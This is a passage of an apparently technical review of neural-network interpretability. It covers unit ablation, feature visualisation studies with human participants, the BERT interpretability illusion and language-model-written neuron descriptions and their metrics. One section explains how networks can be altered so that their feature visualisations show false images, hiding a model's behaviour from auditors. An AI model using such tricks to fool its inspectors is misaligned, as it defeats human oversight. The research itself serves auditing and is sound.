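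Studies of units selective for faces and other categories have since reported similar effects. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, found that removing units selective for different categories caused distinct recognition problems. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that suppressing the 10% of units most selective for faces in a model called Topo-Omni impaired its perception of faces, and that artificially activating face-selective regions biased the model towards perceiving a face whatever the input.

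These findings are compatible with those of Morcos and of Leavitt. GAN dissection and the experiments on Topo-Omni changed groups of units and measured one kind of output, whereas Morcos and colleagues removed single units and measured the loss over all classes. A trained network can also depend heavily on its face units even if different training would have produced an equally good network without any. The causal studies do not show that selectivity alone identifies the units that matter. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that in the late layers of a vision transformer, the features that drove classification differed from the most active ones, which tended to work against it.

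In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) looked for units selective for faces, bodies and scenes in 35 trained networks and 20 with random weights. All the trained networks had such units, while none of the random ones met the same strict criterion for all three categories. But when they used a second standard set of test images, they identified very different units. The paper might seem to offer further evidence that selective units are unimportant.

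Dipani and Ratan Murty then tested whether the selective units were necessary or sufficient for predicting activity in the human brain. Using 485 photographs, they fitted linear models that predicted brain responses from the units in one layer of a network, and then tested the models on 515 other photographs. Leaving out the selective units made little difference to the predictions, while using only those units made them substantially worse. They conclude that the selective units are neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting brain activity.

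Hu and colleagues, who include Ratan Murty, cite this study together with Morcos and colleagues for the claim that selectivity is a poor predictor of "task importance". The brain experiment does not support that claim, because it does not measure how well the networks perform their own tasks without the selective units. A unit could be essential for recognising faces in photographs and still add nothing to a prediction of brain activity if the other units in its layer can predict that activity equally well without it.

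### Four versions of one hypothesis

In their position paper, Leavitt and Morcos write four drafts of a claim about neurons. In the first, feature-selective neurons are "the foundation" of how deep networks function. No experiment could contradict this claim, because nobody has said what it would mean for it to be false.

The second version predicts that if feature selectivity is important, researchers should find feature-selective neurons. This prediction is falsifiable because a search could find none. It does not specify how many such neurons to expect by chance, but the random networks of Dipani and Ratan Murty provide that baseline. Finding feature-selective neurons also would not show that the network uses them.

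The third version replaces "important" with "necessary to maximise test accuracy" and predicts that ablating single selective neurons will lower accuracy. The claim is now causal and specifies an experiment to test it, but it is still too easy to confirm. Ablating the bed unit in AlexNet lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points, which would confirm the prediction even if ablating an unselective unit lowered accuracy just as much.

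The fourth version predicts where the damage will occur and how it will vary. Ablating a neuron that is selective for curves should lower accuracy on images that contain curves, such as round objects, in proportion to how selective the neuron is. This version also includes the rival hypothesis that the network relies more on combinations of neurons, in which case removing a direction that represents curves should do more damage than ablating single neurons. The results of Zhou and colleagues partly fit the first prediction, although they studied classes instead of features and found a correlation, which is weaker than proportionality.

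*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) suggests that a language model can rely on a distinction without relying much on a single unit that makes it. One readable unit in the model distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating this unit changed the model's loss by less than 0.001. Removing the corresponding direction from the layer's output, and so from all the units that carry it, increased the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same length. The increase was also larger at function words than elsewhere. The comparison would be stronger if the activations varied as much along the random direction as along the real one, since removing a direction with little variation has little effect.

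The fourth version does not separate necessity from sufficiency, although Leavitt and Morcos say it does. Both its experiments remove something and measure the loss of accuracy, which tests necessity. Earlier in the same paper, they write that single-neuron ablation cannot establish whether class selectivity is sufficient for good performance, and removing a direction has the same limitation. The fourth version instead separates necessary information in single neurons from necessary information in combinations of them.

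Removing a unit doesn't reliably show whether it is sufficient for an output. Suppose a network outputs "dog" when either unit A or unit B is active, and every dog activates both. A is sufficient, but switching it off has no more effect than switching off an irrelevant unit C, because B is still active. If the network instead outputs "dog" only when both A and B are active, switching off A eliminates every "dog" output, even though A alone is not sufficient.

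To test sufficiency, researchers can keep A and switch off the rest of its layer, much as Amjad and colleagues did when they found that 100 units preserved full accuracy. They can also activate A when there is no dog in the picture and see whether the network outputs "dog", similar to the experiment that activated Topo-Omni's face units. Either result holds only for a network whose other layers still work normally.

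The training experiments also do not show whether the selective units of an ordinary network would be sufficient to do the task without the others. Leavitt and Morcos conclude from these experiments that selectivity is not sufficient, because networks whose units were more selective classified images less accurately. But this result shows only that high average selectivity does not guarantee good performance.

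## Feature visualisations tested with human observers

The claim that a unit in an image network detects beds or curves often comes from a feature visualisation. A computer searches for the image that most strongly activates the unit, a procedure known as activation maximisation, and a researcher infers the unit's role from the result. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, applied this procedure to every channel of GoogLeNet (also known as Inception V1), a network trained on ImageNet photographs. The researchers wrote in Google Research's announcement, *Feature Visualization* (2017), that they could visualise what every neuron in the network detects. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* uses the pictures as names for neurons, because hundreds of index numbers are hard to remember.

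If such a picture shows what a unit detects, people who have seen it should be able to predict which other images activate the unit. Several experiments have tested this.

### How the images are made

The search usually starts from random noise. At each step, a computer finds the gradient of the unit's activation a(x) with respect to every pixel, using the same backward pass that produces a saliency map, and changes the image x a little in that direction:

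x ← x + η × ∂a(x)/∂x,

where η sets the size of the step. For unit A of the two-pixel network, the gradient is +1 for the left pixel and −1 for the right. If the pixels start at 0.5 and 0.4, steps of 0.1 brighten the left one and darken the right one until the image is white on the left and black on the right. The activation rises from 0.1 to 1.

In a deep network, this plain search ends in noise-like patterns that activate the unit strongly but do not occur in real photographs. Researchers therefore add a regulariser R(x), a penalty for images that look unnatural, and search for

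x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)],

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. A common penalty is on differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses noise but also discourages genuine edges. Researchers can also shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Or they can restrict the search to images that a second network, trained on photographs, is able to generate. This gives the most realistic pictures, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the generator.

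Even a perfect search can return a misleading image, as in Huszár's example of the unit that responds to noise. Measure each of 10,000 pixels by its distance from mid-grey, in units where static has a standard deviation of 1, and let the unit compute

a(x) = max(0, 10,000 − ½ Σ xᵢ²).

For static, the sum of squares is close to 10,000, so the activation is about 5,000. For a clear, bright sky whose pixels all lie 2 units from grey, the sum is 40,000 and the activation is zero. The unit therefore separates static from the sky very well. But the gradient at each pixel is −xᵢ, so every step of the search moves every pixel towards grey, and the search ends at a plain grey square with an activation of 10,000. Someone who had seen only the square and had to choose whether static or the sky activates the unit more would probably choose the sky. Regularisation would not help, because a penalty on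 differences between neighbouring pixels also favours the square.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants reference images for a unit of GoogLeNet, normally nine that activate it strongly and nine that activate it least. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activates the unit more, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. One photograph came from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom. The reference images were either synthetic, made with the method of Olah and colleagues, or ImageNet photographs, which served as the baseline.

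Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second. The table gives the share of correct choices.

| Reference images | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One strongest, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

Participants performed close to chance without any reference images, so the synthetic images did help. But strong examples from a dataset helped more, and finding them is simpler than optimising an image. Participants in the first experiment were also more confident with natural images and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

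The last row matters because publications often show a single image per unit. A person who knew the answer 28% of the time and guessed the rest of the time would score 64%.

Borowski and colleagues also checked whether the units that researchers choose to publish are unusually easy to understand. Accuracy was slightly higher for hand-picked units than for random ones, but the difference was not significant for either kind of image (p = 0.18 for synthetic, 0.59 for natural). They conclude that hand-picking is a minor concern. However, the experiment had only ten participants and took its hand-picked units from one type of branch in the network, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. A more informative result is that participants were more accurate with natural images even on the units picked for their clear visualisations. In the second experiment, people with experience of such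 networks did no better than lay people.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people usually explain a unit to understand how it behaves on natural images. That is a good answer if the question is which pictures are more useful, but it leaves open whether participants understood the unit or just matched similar scenes. For example, if a unit responds to dogs' eyes, a participant who wrongly thinks it responds to whole dog faces will still choose correctly between a dog and a car.

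### Covering part of a photograph

Synthetic images should be good at showing whether a unit responds to eyes or to whole faces. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation separates what causes a unit's behaviour from what merely occurs alongside those causes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by asking people to predict the effect of an intervention.

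The experimenters took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered in a flat colour. In one copy, the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants saw nine reference images and chose the copy they thought activated the unit more. Both copies show the same scene, so participants can't rely on recognising a dog, for example. They have to know whether covering its eyes matters more than covering its muzzle. This tests causal understanding more directly than a choice between two unrelated photographs.

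The experiments involved 323 crowdworkers, with 50 in each of the five conditions of the main comparison. Each answered 18 main questions.

| Reference images | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic | 67% (68% in the paper's abstract) |
| Natural, blurred natural, or a mix of natural and synthetic | 66–67% |

Participants who saw no reference images knew nothing about the unit, yet they scored 60%, ten points above chance. They could do so by assuming that covering the main object in a photograph matters more than covering the background. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63%, as would always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied part of the image. Synthetic reference images raised the score by seven or eight points, a little over one more correct answer in 18, which closed only about a fifth of the gap between 60% and a perfect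 score.

The paper's two first authors took the test themselves and scored only one to six points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. Some of the difficulty came from the task itself, because a square of fixed size cannot neatly cover every feature, and people did worse when the two copies differed little in activation. These limits applied to every type of reference image, so they do not explain why synthetic images had no clear advantage over photographs. The margin of error in each condition is about three to five points, so either type of image could have a small advantage but not a large one.

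### Larger networks and newer methods

Most of this evidence comes from GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. Units in larger networks might be easier to understand, because a network with more units can more easily use separate units for unrelated things. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task with nine networks, which had between 6.8 and 89 million parameters and were trained on between one million and 400 million images. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

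With natural reference images, people scored around 80% for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Natural images again helped people more than synthetic ones wherever the experiment compared the two. It did not test synthetic images for vision transformers, which had no generally accepted method for producing them. Synthetic images were more helpful for a network trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered to mislead a network, but they were still much less helpful than natural ones.

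These scores also depended on using the most extreme test photographs. In a slightly harder version with two of the networks, the test photographs came from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic images and dropped sharply with natural ones. The participants had learned something about what activates a unit most strongly but much less about its ordinary behaviour.

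The result does not cover today's largest vision models. It also concerns only single units, so a larger network might still be easier to understand through combinations of units. Testing every unit this way is also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that covering the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet alone would cost about $25,000.

Perhaps the fault lies in how the images are made. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that for a vision transformer the method of Olah and colleagues produces images with far more fine detail than photographs have. Their alternative, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO fixes the magnitudes r at their average over natural images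 and optimises only the phases φ:

x = F⁻¹(r × e^(iφ)),

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves together. The image therefore cannot fill up with fine noise, and there is no penalty weight λ to choose.

Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people for a version of the covering task with three networks and analysed the answers of 174. Participants saw MACO images (with or without a mask that fades out unimportant regions), images made with Olah's method, or no images. Compared with no images, MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2 with the mask and 2.5 without it, which would raise accuracy from 60% to 75% and 79% respectively. The effect of images from Olah's method was not statistically significant. Its estimated size would raise accuracy from 60% to about 66%, which is close to the gain in the 2021 experiment, so the two results agree better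 than their significance tests suggest.

MACO's advantage over the older method is good evidence of progress, but the experiment did not include natural photographs, the baseline that the older method had failed to beat. It also used only units in the output layer, each of which stands for a known class such as "broccoli" or "peacock". Such units can make the answer easy to guess. In a pilot that placed the squares as in the 2021 study, people who saw no visualisations were right 83% of the time, because one square often covered only background. For the final version, the researchers put that square on a different object or on another part of the same object.

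Fel and colleagues excluded 17 people for scoring significantly below chance. Some may have misread the instructions, but a misleading visualisation could also cause below-chance scores, and an experiment on visualisations should count that as a failure of the method.

### Networks altered to show false images

The experiments described so far tested what people can learn from visualisations of ordinary networks. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a visualisation has to reflect the unit's behaviour. They altered GoogLeNet so that its units responded to photographs almost as before, but the units' visualisations showed something else, such as the Mona Lisa.

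The method relies on the fact that the images produced during the search never look like photographs. A small added classifier, E, outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and it is right 99.49% of the time. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The altered unit A combines them as follows, where k is a large constant:

B = max(0, D − kE), C = max(0, F + kE − k), A = B + C.

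Let k be 100. For a photograph of feathers with F = 8 and D = 0, E is 1, so B is 0, C is 8 and A outputs 8. For a photograph of a doughnut with F = 0 and D = 9, E is again 1, so B and C are both 0 and A outputs 0. In photographs, A therefore responds to feathers. During a visualisation, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. The search therefore maximises the activation of the doughnut unit and produces a picture of a doughnut. When the researchers modified every unit in the last layer this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

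A second method needs no classifier because optimised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any natural image does. Geirhos and colleagues added computations to a ResNet-50 network that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the highest value they had seen for natural images. All 512 units in one layer then produced nearly the same visualisation, and the network's accuracy did not change.

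A developer could use such tricks to hide a network's behaviour from an outside auditor, though the researchers make clear that most developers have no such intention. They acknowledge that an auditor who knew about a particular trick could probably detect it, but there are many possible variants. The altered networks are also a proof of concept for ordinary ones, because they show that a network can process synthetic images and photographs along separate paths.

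To see whether this also happens without tampering, Geirhos and colleagues compared activations throughout an unaltered GoogLeNet. If a visualisation of the "cat" output shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They scaled similarity so that 1 was typical of two photographs of the same class and 0 was typical of two photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and similarity rose only in the last third.

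Synthetic images might score lower simply because they look strange, but photographs from two other datasets, one containing only objects outside the ImageNet classes, were still far more similar to others of their own class through most of the network. A harder problem is that the check favours realistic images. A picture that isolated the cause of an activation would leave out the grass, sky and other usual surroundings of a cow, so it would activate fewer of the units that photographs of cows activate. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that if a unit responds only to grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check without revealing that the unit responds to the grass rather than the cow.

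They conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. The low scores are evidence of a mismatch in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects. But the general conclusion is too broad, because it relies on a check of one method on the output units of one network, using ten classes.

### What the extremes of a function can reveal

The same paper proves that no better search method could remove the problem entirely. Even an ideal visualisation gives only the inputs where a unit's activation is lowest and highest, along with those two activation values. Suppose two units take the brightness x of one pixel, between 0 and 1, as input. The first outputs max(0, 2x − 1) and the second outputs min(1, 2x). Both output 0 for a black pixel and 1 for a white one, so both units can have the same visualisation. For a mid-grey pixel (x = 0.5), however,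 the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. A user who knows only the extremes must make the same prediction for both, and the best choice, 0.5, is off by half the full range for each unit.

Geirhos and colleagues show that feature visualisations cannot guarantee reliable predictions of a unit's activation for neural networks in general. For any unit and any rule for predicting activation from a visualisation, there is a unit with the same visualisation for which the rule does no better than always guessing the midpoint between the maximum and minimum activation. The user also cannot reliably tell whether a new input's activation will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that the activation only rises as the inputs increase does not help. Visualisations can guarantee reliable predictions for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable.

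The participants' score of 82% is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the worst case. Trained units may usually be easier to predict from their visualisations. The experiment also used only test photographs from the two ends of each unit's range, where knowing the extremes helps most. The theorem still rules out trusting a visualisation without some further knowledge of the unit.

The theory also suggests that more linear units should be easier to interpret. In human data for 84 units of GoogLeNet, Geirhos and colleagues found that people tended to understand a unit less well when its search path bent more sharply, a moderate correlation of −0.36. But the correlation appeared only for the first few steps of the search, and a second measure of linearity showed no relation, so they call the evidence preliminary.

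### Visualisation as one source of evidence

Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and described it as a building block to combine with other tools. In one example, the optimised image for a unit showed a pair of eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimised several images at once while rewarding differences between them. Some of these images had no eyes, so they revised the hypothesis to fur texture. The photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, which they took as a sign that single neurons may not be the right things to study.

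Much of the later criticism is compatible with this view. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it, and always alongside other methods such as natural examples. They add that even this combination may be unreliable, because other researchers have shown how to manipulate a unit's strongest natural examples too.

In a 2021 experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues tested one such combination. Participants who saw five photographs and four synthetic images predicted the effect of a covered patch no better than those who saw only one kind of image. That counts against the idea that the two kinds make up for each other's weaknesses, at least when people see them for only a few seconds and cannot run their own tests. Olah and colleagues had in mind a researcher who uses such images to form a hypothesis and then tests it. None of the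 experiments measured how often these hypotheses survive testing, or whether researchers who start from photographs alone would do just as well.

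## Neurons described from their strongest examples

In those experiments, photographs that strongly activate a unit worked better than synthetic images, and researchers often explain a unit by looking at such examples. A researcher runs a large dataset through the network, sorts the inputs by how strongly they activate the unit, looks at the first ten or twenty, and names what they share. Software can also name the pattern. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), a language model writes one sentence about a unit from at most five of its strongest examples, then checks that sentence on further examples and some random ones.

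### A label that fits every example

Suppose a network processes 100,000 sentences and one of its units is active on 1,000 of them. The 20 sentences that activate it most are all about baking, so a researcher labels it a baking unit. But the 100,000 sentences include 200 about baking, and the unit is active on only 50 of those. The other 950 sentences that activate it are about house paint, football and other topics.

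Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit, here 50/200 = 25%. Recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the label, here 50/1,000 = 5%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.08 out of 1. The label still fits poorly if stronger activations count for more. If the unit's activation averages 5 on the 50 baking sentences that activate it and 1 on the other 950 inputs, the baking sentences account for only 250/1,200, or 21%, of its total activation.

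Adding 20 random sentences to the check would probably not expose the error. A sentence contradicts the label if it is about baking but doesn't activate the unit (150 sentences), or if it activates the unit but isn't about baking (950 sentences). These sentences make up 1.1% of the collection, so a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 80% of the time.

### The BERT illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this problem in a language model that represents each sentence as 768 numbers. They treated each number as the activation of one neuron in the final layer. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported a historical event, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a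 pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have seen a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. Some sets held the ten sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, and others held the top ten for a random direction, which is a mixture of neurons. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not how the researchers had chosen them.

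| Sentences shown | Number judged | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The low figure for random sentences shows that the annotators did not see patterns everywhere. Random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, produced patterns just as often as single neurons did, so a pattern in a neuron's top examples is no evidence that the neuron is a special unit of meaning. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

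Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes of the illusion. The first is that each dataset covers a narrow slice of language, and a simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from BERT's representation of it. The second is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top ten sentences for almost any direction may come from one cluster and share a topic unrelated to the direction. To test this, they measured how closely the distances among top sentences matched the distances between nearest neighbours. The score averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. This difference supports the explanation, but both scores are low on a scale from 0 to 1, and the result doesn't show how much of the illusion the clustering accounts for. The third cause is annotator error. One annotator reported 1.6 patterns per direction and another reported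 0.56.

They also found that, in any one dataset, the frequency of a common word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs. This held in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs. Chance alone would produce 1.7% in a single dataset and almost none in all four, so a few of these relations are probably real. But a researcher who checked only one dataset would find over ten times as many relations as hold in all four.

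They advise testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its own results are less at risk from the illusion, partly because it used a mixed corpus and each neuron's top examples came from at least two parts of that corpus. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations came from only one kind of text.

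### Descriptions written and scored by language models

Large language models have far too many units for people to describe by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, therefore had GPT-4 describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the text excerpts that activate the neuron most, and write the activation beside each token (a word or part of a word).
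2. Ask GPT-4 for a short description of what activates the neuron.
3. Give GPT-4 only the description and some other excerpts, and ask it to predict the activation at every token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. This is the auto-interpretability score, and this way of obtaining it is called simulation.

*Circuit Insights* (2025) illustrates the format with five tokens, "This feature activated the most", whose activations on a scale from 0 to 10 are 0, 0, 0, 2 and 10. If the model predicts 10 for "most" and 0 for the rest, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.98. The correlation would be the same if the model predicted 1 for "most", because correlation ignores scale.

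OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary that accompanied the paper, reports descriptions for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the "vast majority" scored poorly. The summary also warns that the descriptions capture a correlation and could fail on unusual texts.

Later work mostly describes the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of neurons. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item is a latent. Because a single SAE can have over 100,000 latents, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced tests that need less computation. In detection, a language model is given the description and several excerpts and predicts which excerpts activate the latent.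 In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model classifies the marked tokens as fitting the description or not.

By their estimate, scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 3.1 70B costs $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation costs $3,600 if the model predicts all the activations at once and $18,700 if it predicts them token by token. (*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts the saving over simulation at about 150 times, but by these figures it is between 5 and 32 times when the same model does the scoring.) The median description scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while descriptions assigned at random scored 0.51. Human ratings of 81 descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

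Fuzzing and detection scores can disagree, sometimes in useful ways. One latent was described as responding to verbs that connect a subject with further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because it identified the right kind of word but not the contexts where the latent responds to it.

Paulo and colleagues also compared descriptions written from the strongest examples with descriptions written from the whole range of activation. Sampling the whole range gave better scores on average, though not for every latent. For one latent, the strongest examples suggested the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Examples from the whole range also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and adding these to the description raised its detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. For a latent that responds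 to food, the language model given the wider sample wrote a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54 on detection, against 0.89 for the description based on the strongest examples.

A baseline in *Circuit Insights* draws 15 examples at random from the 1,000 strongest. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several language-model agents to describe neurons that each respond to several unrelated things, and scores the descriptions by correlation on held-out text.

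### False positives, false negatives and causal effect

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the GPT-4 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description, then they put these into sentences and recorded whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the description.

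Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Pairing descriptions with random neurons gave an F1 of zero, so the descriptions contain information. But in the test sentences, a neuron described as "days of the week" was active for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. This lowers recall, because every weak activation that a description leaves out counts as a miss, but it makes high precision easier to reach. Even so, on average 36% of the inputs that fit a description did not activate the neuron at all.

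A description with such errors can still get a high simulation score because Bills and colleagues computed each score from ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" and has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The description's precision is 0.5 if both years are equally common in the test. If 1% of excerpts in the corpus mention "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, so the error would usually go unnoticed.

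Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect what the model does, using activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another input. A model that reads "The year after 2023 is" should continue with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the values they have for "2000" should change the answer to 2001. They ran such tasks with numbers, verbs, time expressions and places. Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions changed the output about as often as the same number of random neurons, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by measuring their activation on the relevant words did much better than either group.

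The network therefore used some neurons that respond to these concepts, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them. This is consistent with OpenAI's own account, which had listed the lack of information about downstream effects as a limitation. The result matters to anyone who wants to use the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit.

Some units may be easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a latent that makes a model produce words about reputation. It is active wherever such a word is likely to come next. Those contexts are hard to summarise, and the description of its inputs scored only 0.6 on detection.

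### Checking the metrics

A researcher can also test a metric by giving it a description known to be wrong, as Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) did for 18 metrics in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They start with six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that responds to pets. The label "animal" has perfect recall, since every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, but its precision is 0.5. The label "dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.67. Only "pet" is perfect on both. Perhaps the most common evaluation, asking people whether a unit's top inputs fit a label, measures only recall, so it cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal".

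Their two sanity checks generalise this example. One randomly removes half of the inputs that count as fitting a correct description, to mimic a description that is too narrow. The other adds random inputs until twice as many count as fitting, to mimic one that is too broad. A good metric's score should fall in both cases. Five metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU (intersection over union, a measure of overlap) and the area under the precision–recall curve.

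Correlation passed only when the inputs were sampled uniformly. When half of them were top examples, as in Bills and colleagues' score, making the description too broad lowered the score for only 60% of real units, compared with 99.9% under uniform sampling. On units whose role was already known, correlation also separated correct descriptions from wrong ones less well with the biased sample (0.66 against 0.88, where 1 is perfect).

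Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on active and inactive inputs, failed because most units are rarely active. Suppose a unit is active on one input in 1,000 and has a perfect description. If the description is then broadened to fit twice as many inputs, precision falls from 100% to 50%, but balanced accuracy falls only to 99.95%. Detection and fuzzing have the same weakness when the inactive excerpts are chosen at random. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest taking harder counterexamples from similar latents.

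*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses a stricter test set, with 20 active excerpts, ten completely inactive ones and ten near misses. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a language model write texts that should activate a latent according to its description and texts that should not, then measures the difference in activation. This tests the description on new inputs, but a description that is too narrow can still score well. For example, "black cats" would score well for a latent that responds to all cats, because texts about black cats would activate it strongly.

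### Unstable scores and rules that ignore the description

Even a sensible metric is of little use if the score changes every time. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation,

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within),

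where σ²_between is the variance between latents and σ²_within is the variance between repeated scores of the same latent. Values below 0.5 count as poor. When only the random draw changed, the ICC of detection was 0.18 for one language model and 0.07 for another, and that of simulation was about zero. The ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, for simulation and detection alike.

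In both models, these choices together caused more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did. Errors from the random draw partly average out over hundreds of latents, so they are a bigger problem for claims about single latents than for comparisons between averages. The choice of corpus can shift the average itself. For one model, the mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four corpora. Some of this difference may be real, since a latent can be specific to one kind of text, but two similar collections of web text also gave inconsistent rankings. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several random draws and reporting the ICC or the overlap between the top latents.

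A stable score could still come from something other than the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of latents and their descriptions. The software marked an average of 3.6 tokens in inactive excerpts and 1.9 in active ones. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number in the inactive excerpts, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that used the descriptions. On 500 new latents, a version of the rule that used only the marks scored 0.902, and the language models scored 0.844.

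Chen then removed the difference in marks. The counting rule fell to chance, but the language model that Chen retested scored only 0.001 lower, so it had not been relying on the marks. Chen therefore does not claim that published rankings are wrong, but a score of 0.84 means little without knowing what a rule that ignores the description would score.

A simple control is to shuffle the descriptions among the latents. On ordinary web text, an open model with eight billion parameters predicted activations with a mean correlation of 0.194 from the correct descriptions and 0.019 from shuffled ones. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies the control to a model that controls a robot. One description of a transport movement scored 0.97, but shuffled descriptions scored 0.92 for the same feature because several features had similar descriptions, so the description was accurate but not specific.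 The paper treats its method as validated on average and each single description as a hypothesis. Shuffling alone would not reveal that some SAEs trained on networks with random weights score close to those trained on trained networks.

### Scoring without a description

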